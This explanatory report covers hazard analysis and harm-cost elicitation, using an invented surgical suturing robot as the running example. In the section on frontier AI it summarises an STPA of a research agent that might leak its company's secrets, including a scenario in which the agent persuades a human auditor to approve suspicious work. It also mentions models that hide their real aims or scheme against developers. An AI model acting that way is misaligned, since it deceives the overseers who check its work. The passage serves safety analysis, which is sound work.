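System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one method for finding dangerous outcomes without listing every state. It rests on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if the parts interact badly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps.

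1. Analysts list the losses, meaning the results that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. They define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
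3. For every command, they look for unsafe control actions by asking whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller did not give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept it up for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take each unsafe action, or why the system might fail to carry out a sound command.

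One branch of an invented analysis shows how this works for the suturing robot. The losses include death or injury of the patient, injury to staff and an abandoned operation. One hazard is that the needle presses on or pierces the wall of a blood vessel it should avoid, which could injure the patient. In the control structure, the surgeon commands the robot's controller, which commands the arms that move the needle. The surgeon gets feedback from a camera image and a status display. One of the surgeon's commands is "stop".

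| How the command becomes unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The surgeon doesn't stop the robot when the needle heads for an artery |
| Given wrongly | The surgeon stops the robot when the needle is halfway through a vessel wall |
| Wrong timing | The surgeon stops the robot only after the needle has entered the artery |
| Wrong duration | The surgeon releases the stop before moving the needle clear of the artery |

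An FMEA of the stop button would probably include the button failing, but it might well leave out the second row of the table, in which the button works. In one loss scenario for that row, the status display shows the step the robot has planned instead of the one it has reached. The surgeon notices an odd movement, reads that the needle is still approaching the tissue, and presses stop. The arm locks, as its designers intended, but the patient's breathing keeps moving the tissue against the fixed needle and the vessel tears.

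Designers could respond by showing the needle's measured position on the display, or by letting a stopped arm yield to the tissue. They also have a new type of event for surgeons to judge, "arm locks with needle in vessel wall".

The number of entries remains manageable. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, give the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Four unsafe versions of each make 80, and four types of loss scenario for each of those make 320. The total in their example is 16 times the number of control actions, although they warn of exponential growth. The real number can be higher because analysts often find several dangerous contexts for one control action. This is a lot of work for a small team, but far less than judging 10²⁰ states.

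Some evidence suggests that the extra work is worthwhile. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports that participants using STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those using FMEA and 21% higher than those using fault trees. They took on average 22 minutes longer than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault-tree users, so part of the advantage may come from the additional time.

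*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more realistic trial. Experts from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessment. The organisers then compared the results with safety problems that had appeared in service, which they had withheld from the participants. The experts found real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. This is encouraging, but the summary of findings gives no count of the flaws STPA found or missed, and Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook.

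### How far hazard lists overlap

If hazard analysis found nearly everything, two competent teams studying the same system would produce nearly the same list. Potts, Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), using a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a blood thinner. They formed two groups of five people with matching jobs and gave both the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks. One group spent six hours on a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a method in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions at each step, and listed 61.

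Only 17 of the 61 risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of those 12 had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match. Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap between the lists that the total number of risks was about 190.

Both groups also missed dangers that people in the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem. The shared diagram covered only the service itself, and the problem was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or injuries from sharp instruments, although the clinics take blood samples. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure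 of the exercise.

STPA users could make the same mistake when drawing a control structure. If their diagram of the suturing robot left out the ward staff who record a patient's medicines, they could analyze every command and still overlook blood thinners, which are also missing from the grid of 20 variables.

The London groups differed in their members, method and time, so the study cannot show which of these caused the mismatch. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined two teams that both used FMEA to study the use of two antibiotics in the same English hospital trust. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists. Of 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years, nine were of types that neither team had identified. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. STPA would prompt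 its users to consider omitted doses, but they are also an obvious failure to consider in FMEA, and two teams of professionals still overlooked them.

Specialist analysts also disagree. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven expert teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant. All the teams had the same documents and could visit the site and question the staff. Teams that took probability into account broadly agreed on how to rank the dangerous scenarios, even though their frequency estimates differed greatly. But rankings that left out probability could lead to completely different conclusions from those that used it. Lauridsen and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which the error ranges teams put on their own estimates were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams,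 so each team was probably too confident.

These studies did not test STPA, whose more detailed questions might make lists more consistent, but they give a reason to be careful with claims of completeness. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) combines STPA with the car industry's hazard analysis to plan 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres at a T-junction. It reports 100% coverage of hazards, but also acknowledges that nobody can identify every hazardous state beforehand. The 100% can therefore refer only to identified hazards, and an overlooked hazard would not lower it.

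The simplest remedy is to have several teams use different methods and check their lists against past incidents, as Potts and colleagues recommend. This takes time, and in a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff completed 8 of the 19 topics they proposed for FMEA and dropped 7 because the participants had no time. A new machine also has few past incidents to check against. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018), a survey of 124 safety practitioners, found that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and the memory of earlier projects, and there are hardly any earlier projects for a robot that sews soft tissue on its own.

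### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model could serve as a cheap extra team. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They gave it a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with losses and hazards from the STPA handbook, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They rated 49 of the scenarios correct and useful and one correct but useless.

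The score for scenarios is too generous. The hazards in the prompt included examples from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these. One accepted scenario was about a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend such entries by arguing that a scenario may be linked to a hazard without involving a particular command. That is true in STPA, but the satellite scenario is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. Without the 22 entries, the score falls from 49 to 27 out of 50, which is close to the results of two earlier tests they summarise, where about half of the outputs or fewer were correct.

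Neither score measures what the model missed. Measuring that would have required a fuller list, from experts or from accident records. In another test, the model judged which of 75 pairs of hazards and losses belonged together. It found every link in the handbook, plus some that were not there. A few of the extra links were sensible ones that had been overlooked in the handbook, such as the link between unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation and physical injury to a non-patient. But this test supplied the hazards and losses, and matching them is much easier than thinking of them. The handbook is also public, so its examples may have been in the model's training data.

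Late-2026 models are far stronger than GPT-4o and probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but omissions may be harder to eliminate. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes a hazard analysis in which the language model's work is self-validating. Such checks could remove wrong entries, but a model that overlooks a hazard when writing a list may overlook it again when checking.

A model doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for finding hazards. An engineer can strike out 11 poor entries from a list of 50 in a few minutes, and finding one serious hazard that the human teams had missed would justify the effort. Designers would need to know how often a model finds such a hazard, and a count of correct entries doesn't measure this.

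### Full coverage or a few severe hazards

Hazard analysis is even harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Khlaaf thinks assessing the risks of such a model is intractable without first defining the conditions it is meant to operate in. The makers of a suturing robot can at least specify the kinds of tissue and operation it is for.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the safety policies of frontier AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

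The control structure and the loss scenarios included people and departments as well as software. In one scenario, the responsible team detects an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious. Mylius argues that addressing such causes would strengthen the safety case. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these scenarios.

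Mylius listed six losses and took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model, an account of how serious harm might come about. The demonstration followed one loss and one hazard, and developed four unsafe control actions in detail. A full analysis would be many times larger, so companies must choose between working towards full coverage and concentrating on a few severe hazards. In their safety policies, companies already lean towards concentrating on a few, since they promise protective measures once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, or "tripwires". Mylius recommends this approach when a company has already identified hazards that particularly concern it. Analysts still have to draw the control structure, but they then pursue only the unsafe actions that could lead to the chosen losses.

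This is a sensible use of limited time, but it works only if the company has chosen the right hazards. Mylius started from a ready-made list of hazards, so the demonstration revealed new causes of known hazards but offers little evidence about whether STPA would find hazards a company had not thought of.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for frontier AI for leaving it unclear which hazards developers should look for. Much of the work on these safety cases covers only catastrophes, which one influential proposal defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This leaves out smaller harms, such as psychological harm that a flattering chatbot might do. They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. For example, if developers give a model a goal that doesn't match what they want, it is unclear whether this is a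 hazard in itself, or only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only in a superintelligent model that is scheming against them.

The inconsistency comes from applying a harm threshold to hazards when it should apply to outcomes. A badly specified goal is a condition of the system, like a worn needle-holder, and it might waste a few hours or contribute to a disaster. Analysts who identify the condition first can trace its possible outcomes and then compare each with the threshold. If they count it as a hazard only when they can already foresee a catastrophe, they may miss how a small problem could become a large one.

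Feakins and colleagues also object to arguments that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engineers rely on careful decisions throughout development as well as on test flights. Their own worked example departs less from current practice than this suggests. Its overall goal is to avoid a catastrophic impact, and it covers two events: a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims. Both come from earlier safety case sketches, so the example doesn't show how a developer would find a hazard missing from those sketches.

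### Scoring the hazards on the list

Hazard analysis groups outcomes but doesn't put a cost on them. In the STPA example, the surgeon's mistaken stop is unsafe whether the needle is in a major artery or in a small vein that the surgeon can seal in a minute. STPA users consider the worst surrounding conditions, so they don't need to separate the two cases, but a controller that has to choose between stopping and continuing does.

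FMEA teams usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Shebl and colleagues explain that this is invalid because the ratings are ordinal. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points if the other two ratings are both 8. Raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 points if the other ratings are 3 and 8, although that step may be the difference between a serious injury and a death.

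In an invented example for the suturing robot, a dropped thread might be rated 2 for severity, 9 for probability and 2 for detection, for a product of 36. A fatal cut to an artery might be rated 10, 1 and 3, for a product of 30. A team that ranked failures by these products would deal with the dropped thread first.

The severity ratings may also be too high. The antibiotic teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7, while staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst effects, whereas the staff had seen what happened to the patient. Incident reports are also biased, because, like training data, they can easily contain no example of a rare fatal result.

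Shebl and colleagues also cite Bowles's argument that risk priority numbers generally can't be compared without costs that relate a change on one scale to changes on the others. For the robot, somebody would have to decide how many dropped threads are as bad as one cut artery.

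## Asking people what outcomes cost

Comparing a dropped thread with a cut artery is a matter of judgement, so designers have to ask people. Researchers ask respondents to trade one harm against another harm, a risk or a sum of money.

In the early 1990s, Britain's Department of Transport needed costs for road injuries. *Valuation of Road Accidents* (Hopkin and Simpson, 1995) describes the survey behind its figures. Much the same procedure would suit the maker of a suturing robot.

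1. Experts describe each outcome in plain English, by what the injured person goes through: the pain, the time in hospital, the recovery and any lasting disability.
2. Respondents rank the descriptions and place them on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), which makes them familiar with the whole set.
3. Respondents answer trade-off questions that link each outcome to a common reference, usually death. Death gets a cost of 1 and normal health a cost of 0.
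4. Analysts average the answers, then weight each outcome by how often it occurs within its event type.

The description of an outcome should cover the harm, not the situation that might lead to it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) points out that people can judge a state by what it makes possible later. A surgeon asked to put a cost on "needle 1 mm from an artery" will probably include some of the cost of a cut artery. If the cost function also includes a cost for the cut itself, it counts that harm twice.

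### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, the respondent compares a certain injury with a gamble between normal health and death. Suppose a needle tip has stayed in a patient, who faces a second operation and two weeks off work. A hypothetical treatment would restore the patient to normal health at once if it worked, but would kill the patient if it failed. Most people would accept the treatment if it failed once in a million times, and almost nobody would accept it if it failed half the time. Somewhere between is the indifference point, the probability of death *p* at which the respondent finds the two options equally good. At that point

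cost of the injury = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A respondent who is indifferent at a 1% chance of death has therefore put the injury at 0.01 of a death.

About 450 people completed the British gambles in 1991. The table gives the results for injuries that the police class as serious.

| Injury | Cost as a share of death | Share of serious casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery in 3–4 months | 2.0% | 32% |
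| Recovery in 1–3 years, or mild permanent disability treated without a hospital stay | 5.5% | 41% |
| Mild permanent disability after 1–4 weeks in hospital | 15.1% | 12% |
| Permanent pain and substantial restrictions | 23.3% | 13% |
| Paralysis or severe brain damage | 100% | 2% |

When each injury's cost is weighted by its share of casualties, the average serious injury costs 9.7% as much as a death. About a fifth of that figure comes from the 2% of casualties with the worst injuries. Designers could use the same calculation to get one cost for an event type such as "needle tip breaks off", whose results range from trivial to serious, if they had a cost for each result and an estimate of how often each result happens.

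Gambles on death work poorly for minor harms. For cuts and bruises, the British team instead asked what sum of money would "just make up for" the injury, and the best estimate was £120. The figure for a death was £728,360, about 6,000 times as much, so a gamble would have required people to think clearly about a 1 in 6,000 chance of dying. Another method replaces death in the gamble with a less severe outcome. If a respondent is indifferent between a slightly longer scar and a 1% chance of a second operation, and the second operation is 0.01 times as bad as death, then the scar is 0.0001 times as bad as death. This keeps the probabilities manageable, but errors multiply along the chain. If both answers are double what they should be, the final estimate is four times too high.

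At the other end of the scale, many respondents thought severe brain damage was as bad as death or worse. The survey team set it equal to death without asking about it in a gamble. A designer who wanted a figure could reverse the question, so that death is certain without treatment and a failed treatment leaves the patient with brain damage. If respondents were indifferent between accepting and refusing treatment at an 80% chance of failure, the brain damage would count as 1/0.8, or 1.25, deaths.

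The formula also assumes that people weigh outcomes strictly by their probabilities. Someone who hates gambling with their life will accept only a tiny risk of death, so the formula rates the injury as mild. British respondents could refuse the treatment however small the risk, an answer that, taken literally, gives even permanent pain a cost of zero.

### Trade-off weights and money

Many outcomes differ in several respects. A badly placed stitch may add time in theatre, lengthen the scar and raise the risk of infection, and there are too many combinations to describe each one. In a choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in these attributes, and analysts fit a weight to each attribute. For example, with invented weights of 0.02 per extra minute in theatre and 0.4 per extra centimetre of scar, an extra centimetre of scar would be as bad as 0.4/0.02 =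 20 extra minutes. Adding the weighted attributes together assumes that the effect of each does not depend on the others. This is doubtful here, because 20 more minutes under anaesthetic may matter little to a healthy patient and a great deal to a frail one.

If one of the attributes is a price, the same ratio gives the amount people would pay to avoid a harm. Governments use such amounts to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group would pay for a small reduction in each person's risk that prevents one death among them on average. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026) gives this as the current official figure for analyses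 with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen only because prices and real incomes have.

US transport agencies value injuries as fractions of this amount, using the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The fractions below come from *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) by the FMCSA, the federal agency responsible for commercial truck and bus safety.

| Grade of injury | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million per death |
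|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| 6, maximum | 1 | $14.2 million |

The FAA gives a ruptured spleen and a crushed leg as examples of severe injuries, and extensive second- or third-degree burns as an example of a critical one. The fractions cover only the loss of health and life, and FMCSA adds medical bills, lost earnings and other economic costs separately. Moving from grade 1 to grade 2 multiplies the cost by about 16, while moving from grade 5 to grade 6 less than doubles it, so a team that used the grade numbers as costs would badly misjudge both increases.

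A robot's controller needs only the ratios between harms, and these stay the same whatever value a government puts on a death. Designers need monetary values when they compare a harm with something they can buy, such as a guard for the needle-holder. They should still be careful about borrowing the ratios, because these can differ between countries. A severed spinal cord is a critical injury on the American scale, at 0.593 of a death, while in the British figures paralysis is equal to death.

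### Biases in the answers

The most serious bias for this purpose is insensitivity to the size of a harm. Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, offered 1,299 people a hypothetical health programme that would prevent one, two or four deaths from cardiovascular disease per 1,000 people over ten years, at various yearly prices. Preventing three additional deaths should be worth about three times as much as preventing one, but respondents would pay only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much, depending on the range of prices they saw. The shortfall in any one of the three price groups could be due to chance, but it appeared in all three and agrees with many earlier studies.

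If the costs in a robot's controller had the same bias, a harm three times as bad as another might get only 2.2 times the cost. The controller would then cause one large harm to avoid two and a half small ones, and its designers would have no reason to suspect the survey.

Small probabilities make the problem worse, because people find it hard to tell one tiny risk from another. If someone would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and the same to remove a 5 in 100,000 risk, the implied value of a life is $10 million in the first case and $2 million in the second. *Improving our Understanding of the Cost of Injuries on the Road* (But, 2021), a review of Britain's methods, calls this dependence on the size of the risk a major criticism of the value of a statistical life. It also describes a persistent gap between what people would pay to avoid a harm and what they would accept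 as compensation for it. Britain had still not revised its method for valuing pain and grief since 1997.

Zawadzki and colleagues did not find clear evidence of some expected biases. The average value of a life differed by up to 25% between groups that saw different ranges of prices, but the difference was not statistically significant. Starting with an extreme price had no clear effect on later answers either. Summarising the answers was also difficult, because the mean and median were far apart. When respondents could name any amount for preventing one death per 1,000, the mean was 378 złoty a year and the median was 150. A designer who used the mean would give a lot of weight to a few people with very high values.

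The form of the question can also change the result. The British survey of 1991 used both standard gambles and direct questions about money, which rest on the same theory. *Valuing the Prevention of Non-fatal Road Injuries* (Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, 1995) reports that the two methods gave substantially and systematically different values for the same injuries. A survey that uses only one method would not reveal such a difference, so designers should obtain the most important costs in at least two ways. If a direct gamble puts a burn at 0.01 of a death and a chained one puts it at 0.03, it is sensible to record a range from 0.01 to 0.03. The indifference points are also worth keeping, because designers can use them to audit the finished cost function.

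### Disagreement about whose costs to use

Even perfectly consistent respondents may disagree with each other, and so do governments. Two US agencies changed how they value harm in early 2026, and neither based its decision on a new measurement of how bad the harm was. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance, which valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It went back to one value for all ages because the higher rate raised problems of law and fairness, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency decided in January to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution.

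For the suturing robot, patients know most about living with a scar, surgeons have seen complications that most patients have never heard of, and the hospital pays for the extra hour in theatre. An average of their answers may represent none of these groups, and it depends on how many people from each group took part. It is better to keep each group's answers separate at first and check whether the disagreement would change what the robot does, because often it would not.

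### When a range of costs is enough

Regan and Boutilier developed a method for choosing well when costs are known only roughly. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which a machine takes an action at each step. Each action has a cost and moves the machine from its current state to a new one with known probabilities. A policy specifies which action to take in each state.

Let *f* be a list of how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less, and let *c* be the list of costs. The policy's expected cost is *c · f*, the sum of each cost times its frequency. Elicitation has not fixed *c*, but it has narrowed it down to a set *C* of possible cost functions. In terms of costs (the original uses rewards), the definitions are:

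regret of f under c = c · f − (lowest c · g that any policy g achieves)

maximum regret of f = largest regret of f for any c in C

minimax regret = smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves

Regret is therefore the extra cost of choosing this policy instead of the best one for the true costs. If the true costs are in *C*, no other policy would have been better by more than the maximum regret.

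In an invented example, the robot's designers have two policies. Over a given number of operations, policy 1 causes 2 burns, and policy 2 causes 5 conversions to open surgery, in which the surgeon abandons the keyhole operation and makes a large incision. A conversion costs 1, and the people surveyed agree only that a burn costs between 1 and 5.

| Policy | If a burn costs 1 | If a burn costs 5 | Maximum regret |
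|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1: 2 burns | Cost 2, regret 0 | Cost 10, regret 5 | 5 |
| Policy 2: 5 conversions | Cost 5, regret 3 | Cost 5, regret 0 | 3 |

The designers choose policy 2, since it can be at most 3 worse than policy 1. The policies are equally good when 2 burns are as bad as 5 conversions, so the designers then ask whether a burn is worse than 2.5 conversions. If it is, policy 2 is best for every remaining cost, and if not, policy 1 is, so nobody has to give the exact cost of a burn.

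They can also ask this as a gamble. A burn is worse than 2.5 conversions exactly when a 40% chance of a burn is worse than a certain conversion, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Regan and Boutilier call such yes-or-no questions bound queries, since each answer raises the lower limit on a cost or reduces the upper one. Most people find these questions easier than naming a number.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than choosing the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. Suppose earlier answers had put the cost of a burn between 1 and 3. The worst-case cost is then 6 for policy 1 and 5 for policy 2, so a designer who looked only at worst cases would choose policy 2. But policy 2 could cost as much as 3 more than policy 1, while policy 1 could cost at most 1 more than policy 2, so a designer using minimax regret would choose policy 1.

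### Choosing the next question

A problem with more than a handful of states has too many policies to compare in a table. Regan and Boutilier's program starts with a provisional policy and searches for the cost function and rival policy that give it the largest regret. It adds this pair to a list, finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the listed pairs, and repeats the search for that policy. It stops when no pair gives a larger regret than those already listed. The search for the worst pair is slow, so Regan and Boutilier also tested an approximation, whose average error was well under 10%.

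They compared two rules for choosing the next question. One picks the cost with the widest range between its lower and upper limits. The other multiplies each range by how often the current policy, or its worst-case rival, would incur that cost, and picks the largest product. This second rule skips uncertain costs that neither policy incurs. Under both rules, the question is whether the cost is above the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. The midpoint isn't always the best place to ask. In the example, asking at the midpoint of 3 instead of at 2.5 would leave some regret if the answer were "no".

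In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown costs, the rule that weights by frequency found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average. It took fewer than 100 to prove that a policy was optimal. By then, the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. The widest-range rule reduced the total width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly, because many of its questions were about costs that hardly affected the choice of policy.

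A larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, had 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which on average concerned about 107 of the pairs (12%). When the program maximized the worst-case result instead of minimizing regret, its questions covered 68% of the pairs.

These problems are small, and a computer answered the questions without error from a hidden set of true costs. If a real surgeon misjudged one gamble, the range could exclude the true cost, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The method also assumes that designers know the probabilities and have listed every state, so it cannot supply costs for outcomes nobody has described.

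For the suturing robot, designers could apply the method to event types instead of states. They could simulate a few candidate controllers, count the events each one causes, and compare the controllers in pairs. To find the most by which controller A could be worse than controller B, they would use the upper limit for each event type that A causes more often and the lower limit for each type that A causes less often. With 30 event types, this takes a few lines of arithmetic for each pair.

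The same calculation shows which disagreements affect the choice of policy. If surgeons think a burn is as bad as 3 conversions and patients think it is as bad as 5, both groups should still prefer policy 2. If the surgeons' figure were 2, the groups would prefer different policies, and somebody would have to decide whose costs the robot should use.

### Learning costs from comparisons

People can also compare whole runs of a machine, such as two videos of a robot closing a wound, and leave a program to work out the costs. Most such programs use the Bradley–Terry model. If the runs have total costs *C₁* and *C₂*, the model assumes that a person prefers run 1 with probability

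1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

This probability is 50% when the costs are equal and 88% when run 2 costs 2 more. Training adjusts the estimated cost of each state and action until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

This works well for ranking runs but less well for measuring rare disasters. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that true safety costs usually have a long tail, because one accident tends to lead to others, whereas the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce symmetrical costs. A controller that has to keep its average cost below a limit may then appear safe when it is not. One reason may be that the formula predicts nearly the same choices for large and very large differences in cost. People should prefer the better run 99.995% of the time if the other costs 10 more, and practically always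 if it costs 100 more, so no realistic number of comparisons would distinguish the two cases.

Li and colleagues also have people label each run safe or unsafe. Ordinary training pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe run above zero, and theirs pushes it above a positive margin. They prove that this gives the estimated costs a longer tail, and report that on benchmark tasks their method matched the true safety requirements better than earlier methods. This is a useful correction, but the longer tail may still be too short or too long. The labels don't record whether an unsafe run ended with a scratch or a death, so for a surgical robot the margin would still have to come from something like a standard gamble.

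Disagreement is again a problem when the comparisons come from many people. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider a crowd whose members have different goals but agree on what is unsafe. They prove that if everyone's penalty for an unsafe action is large enough, a cost function learned from unlimited comparisons will rank every safe run above every unsafe one. The penalty must be more than twice the number of steps in a run multiplied by the most points that anyone's personal goals can add or subtract in one step. For a run of 100 steps with at most 1 point per step, it would have to exceed 200 points.

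The learned function also reflects people's personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the function will rank all runs exactly as that group does. In their experiment, where the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others, the learned function still gave safe runs higher scores, but it scored those that suited the majority's goal too highly. If most comparisons for the suturing robot came from one hospital that valued speed, the robot might learn that quick sewing was good in itself. Lin and Brown avoid this by learning a set of safe skills from the crowd and having the machine combine them for each new task. In simulated tasks, this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour while performing about as well as methods that had access to the true safety costs.

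Their result depends on people agreeing about what is unsafe. That is plausible for collisions but less so for the choice between burns and conversions, where every option does some harm and people disagree about which is worse.

### Language models as respondents

A language model could answer thousands of questions about gambles in an afternoon in place of patients, but its answers would be predictions of what people prefer, so designers would have to check them against people's own answers. A researcher could give a model the injury descriptions from the British survey and compare its indifference points with the published ones, but those results have been public since 1995, so the model might simply reproduce them. A fair test would need new descriptions, such as complications of robotic suturing, and new answers from patients.

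A model could give consistent answers and still be wrong about how patients compare a burn with a conversion. It might well value three prevented deaths exactly three times as much as one, which most human respondents fail to do, but this would show only that it can multiply. Asking it the same question a thousand times also would not show how much patients disagree.

A model would be more useful before the survey, when it could find ambiguous descriptions and suggest provisional cost ranges. These ranges should be wide, because a range that excludes the true cost makes the maximum regret meaningless. Designers could then use the regret calculation to find the few costs that affect the choice of policy, and ask patients and surgeons about those.

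## Estimating costs from accident records

Designers can learn from a survey how bad a second operation is, but not how often a broken needle leads to one. If similar machines are already in use, designers can get that frequency from accident records. They need it to average the costs of an event type's possible results, but they still have to get the costs themselves from people.

Few robots have accident records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that accident data are especially hard to find for robots outside industry. It cites one study of surgical robots, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), which covers 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

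### From 2.9 million reports to a rate

The FDA runs a public database, MAUDE, of incidents in which a medical device may have played a part. Manufacturers and hospitals must report these incidents, while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Each report has a label ("malfunction", "injury", "death" or "other") and a free-text description of what happened.

Alemzadeh and colleagues searched the device and manufacturer fields of more than 2.9 million reports, posted from 2000 to 2013, for names connected with surgical robots. After removing duplicates, they kept 10,624 reports. The main robot in use was the da Vinci, whose instruments copy the movements of a surgeon's hands.

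The researchers then wrote a program to extract the type of surgery, the malfunction, any injury, and the surgical team's response from each report's description. Responses included restarting the robot, postponing the operation, and converting it, which means finishing by another method. The program combined dictionaries of complications, operations, instruments and malfunctions with grammatical rules, and detected negation so that "no patient injury" would not count as an injury. The researchers checked the output of each step by hand, and read the injury and death reports made before 2013 to classify the causes of those events. To get rates, they divided the number of events by the number of robotic procedures, which they took from the manufacturer's reports to investors.

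There were about 1.75 million procedures in the period. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The remaining 1,028 reports were labeled "other" or had no label. From 2007 onwards, the rate of injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady, at an average of 83.4 per 100,000 procedures.

Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 232.9 injuries, deaths and conversions per 100,000 procedures, 2.2 times the 106.3 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. But this total counts a conversion as heavily as a death. Deaths alone were nine times as common (52.2 against 5.7 per 100,000) and conversions were three times as common, but the difference in injuries could be due to chance. If an injury costs a tenth as much as a death and conversions cost nothing, the first group's cost per procedure is nearly five times the second's. The robot didn't cause all of this gap, since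 heart operations are dangerous however surgeons perform them.

### Ranking malfunctions by severity

Alemzadeh and colleagues also counted injuries, deaths and conversions for each type of malfunction. The last two columns of the table below give rough costs, in deaths, based on those counts. These costs again count an injury as a tenth of a death, close to the British average for serious road injuries, and leave out conversions. The injury value is only a placeholder, because surgical injuries such as burns differ from road injuries.

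| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Conversions | Cost per 1,000 reports | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 | 17.4 | 19.3 |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Video problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
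| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Other malfunctions | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 62 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

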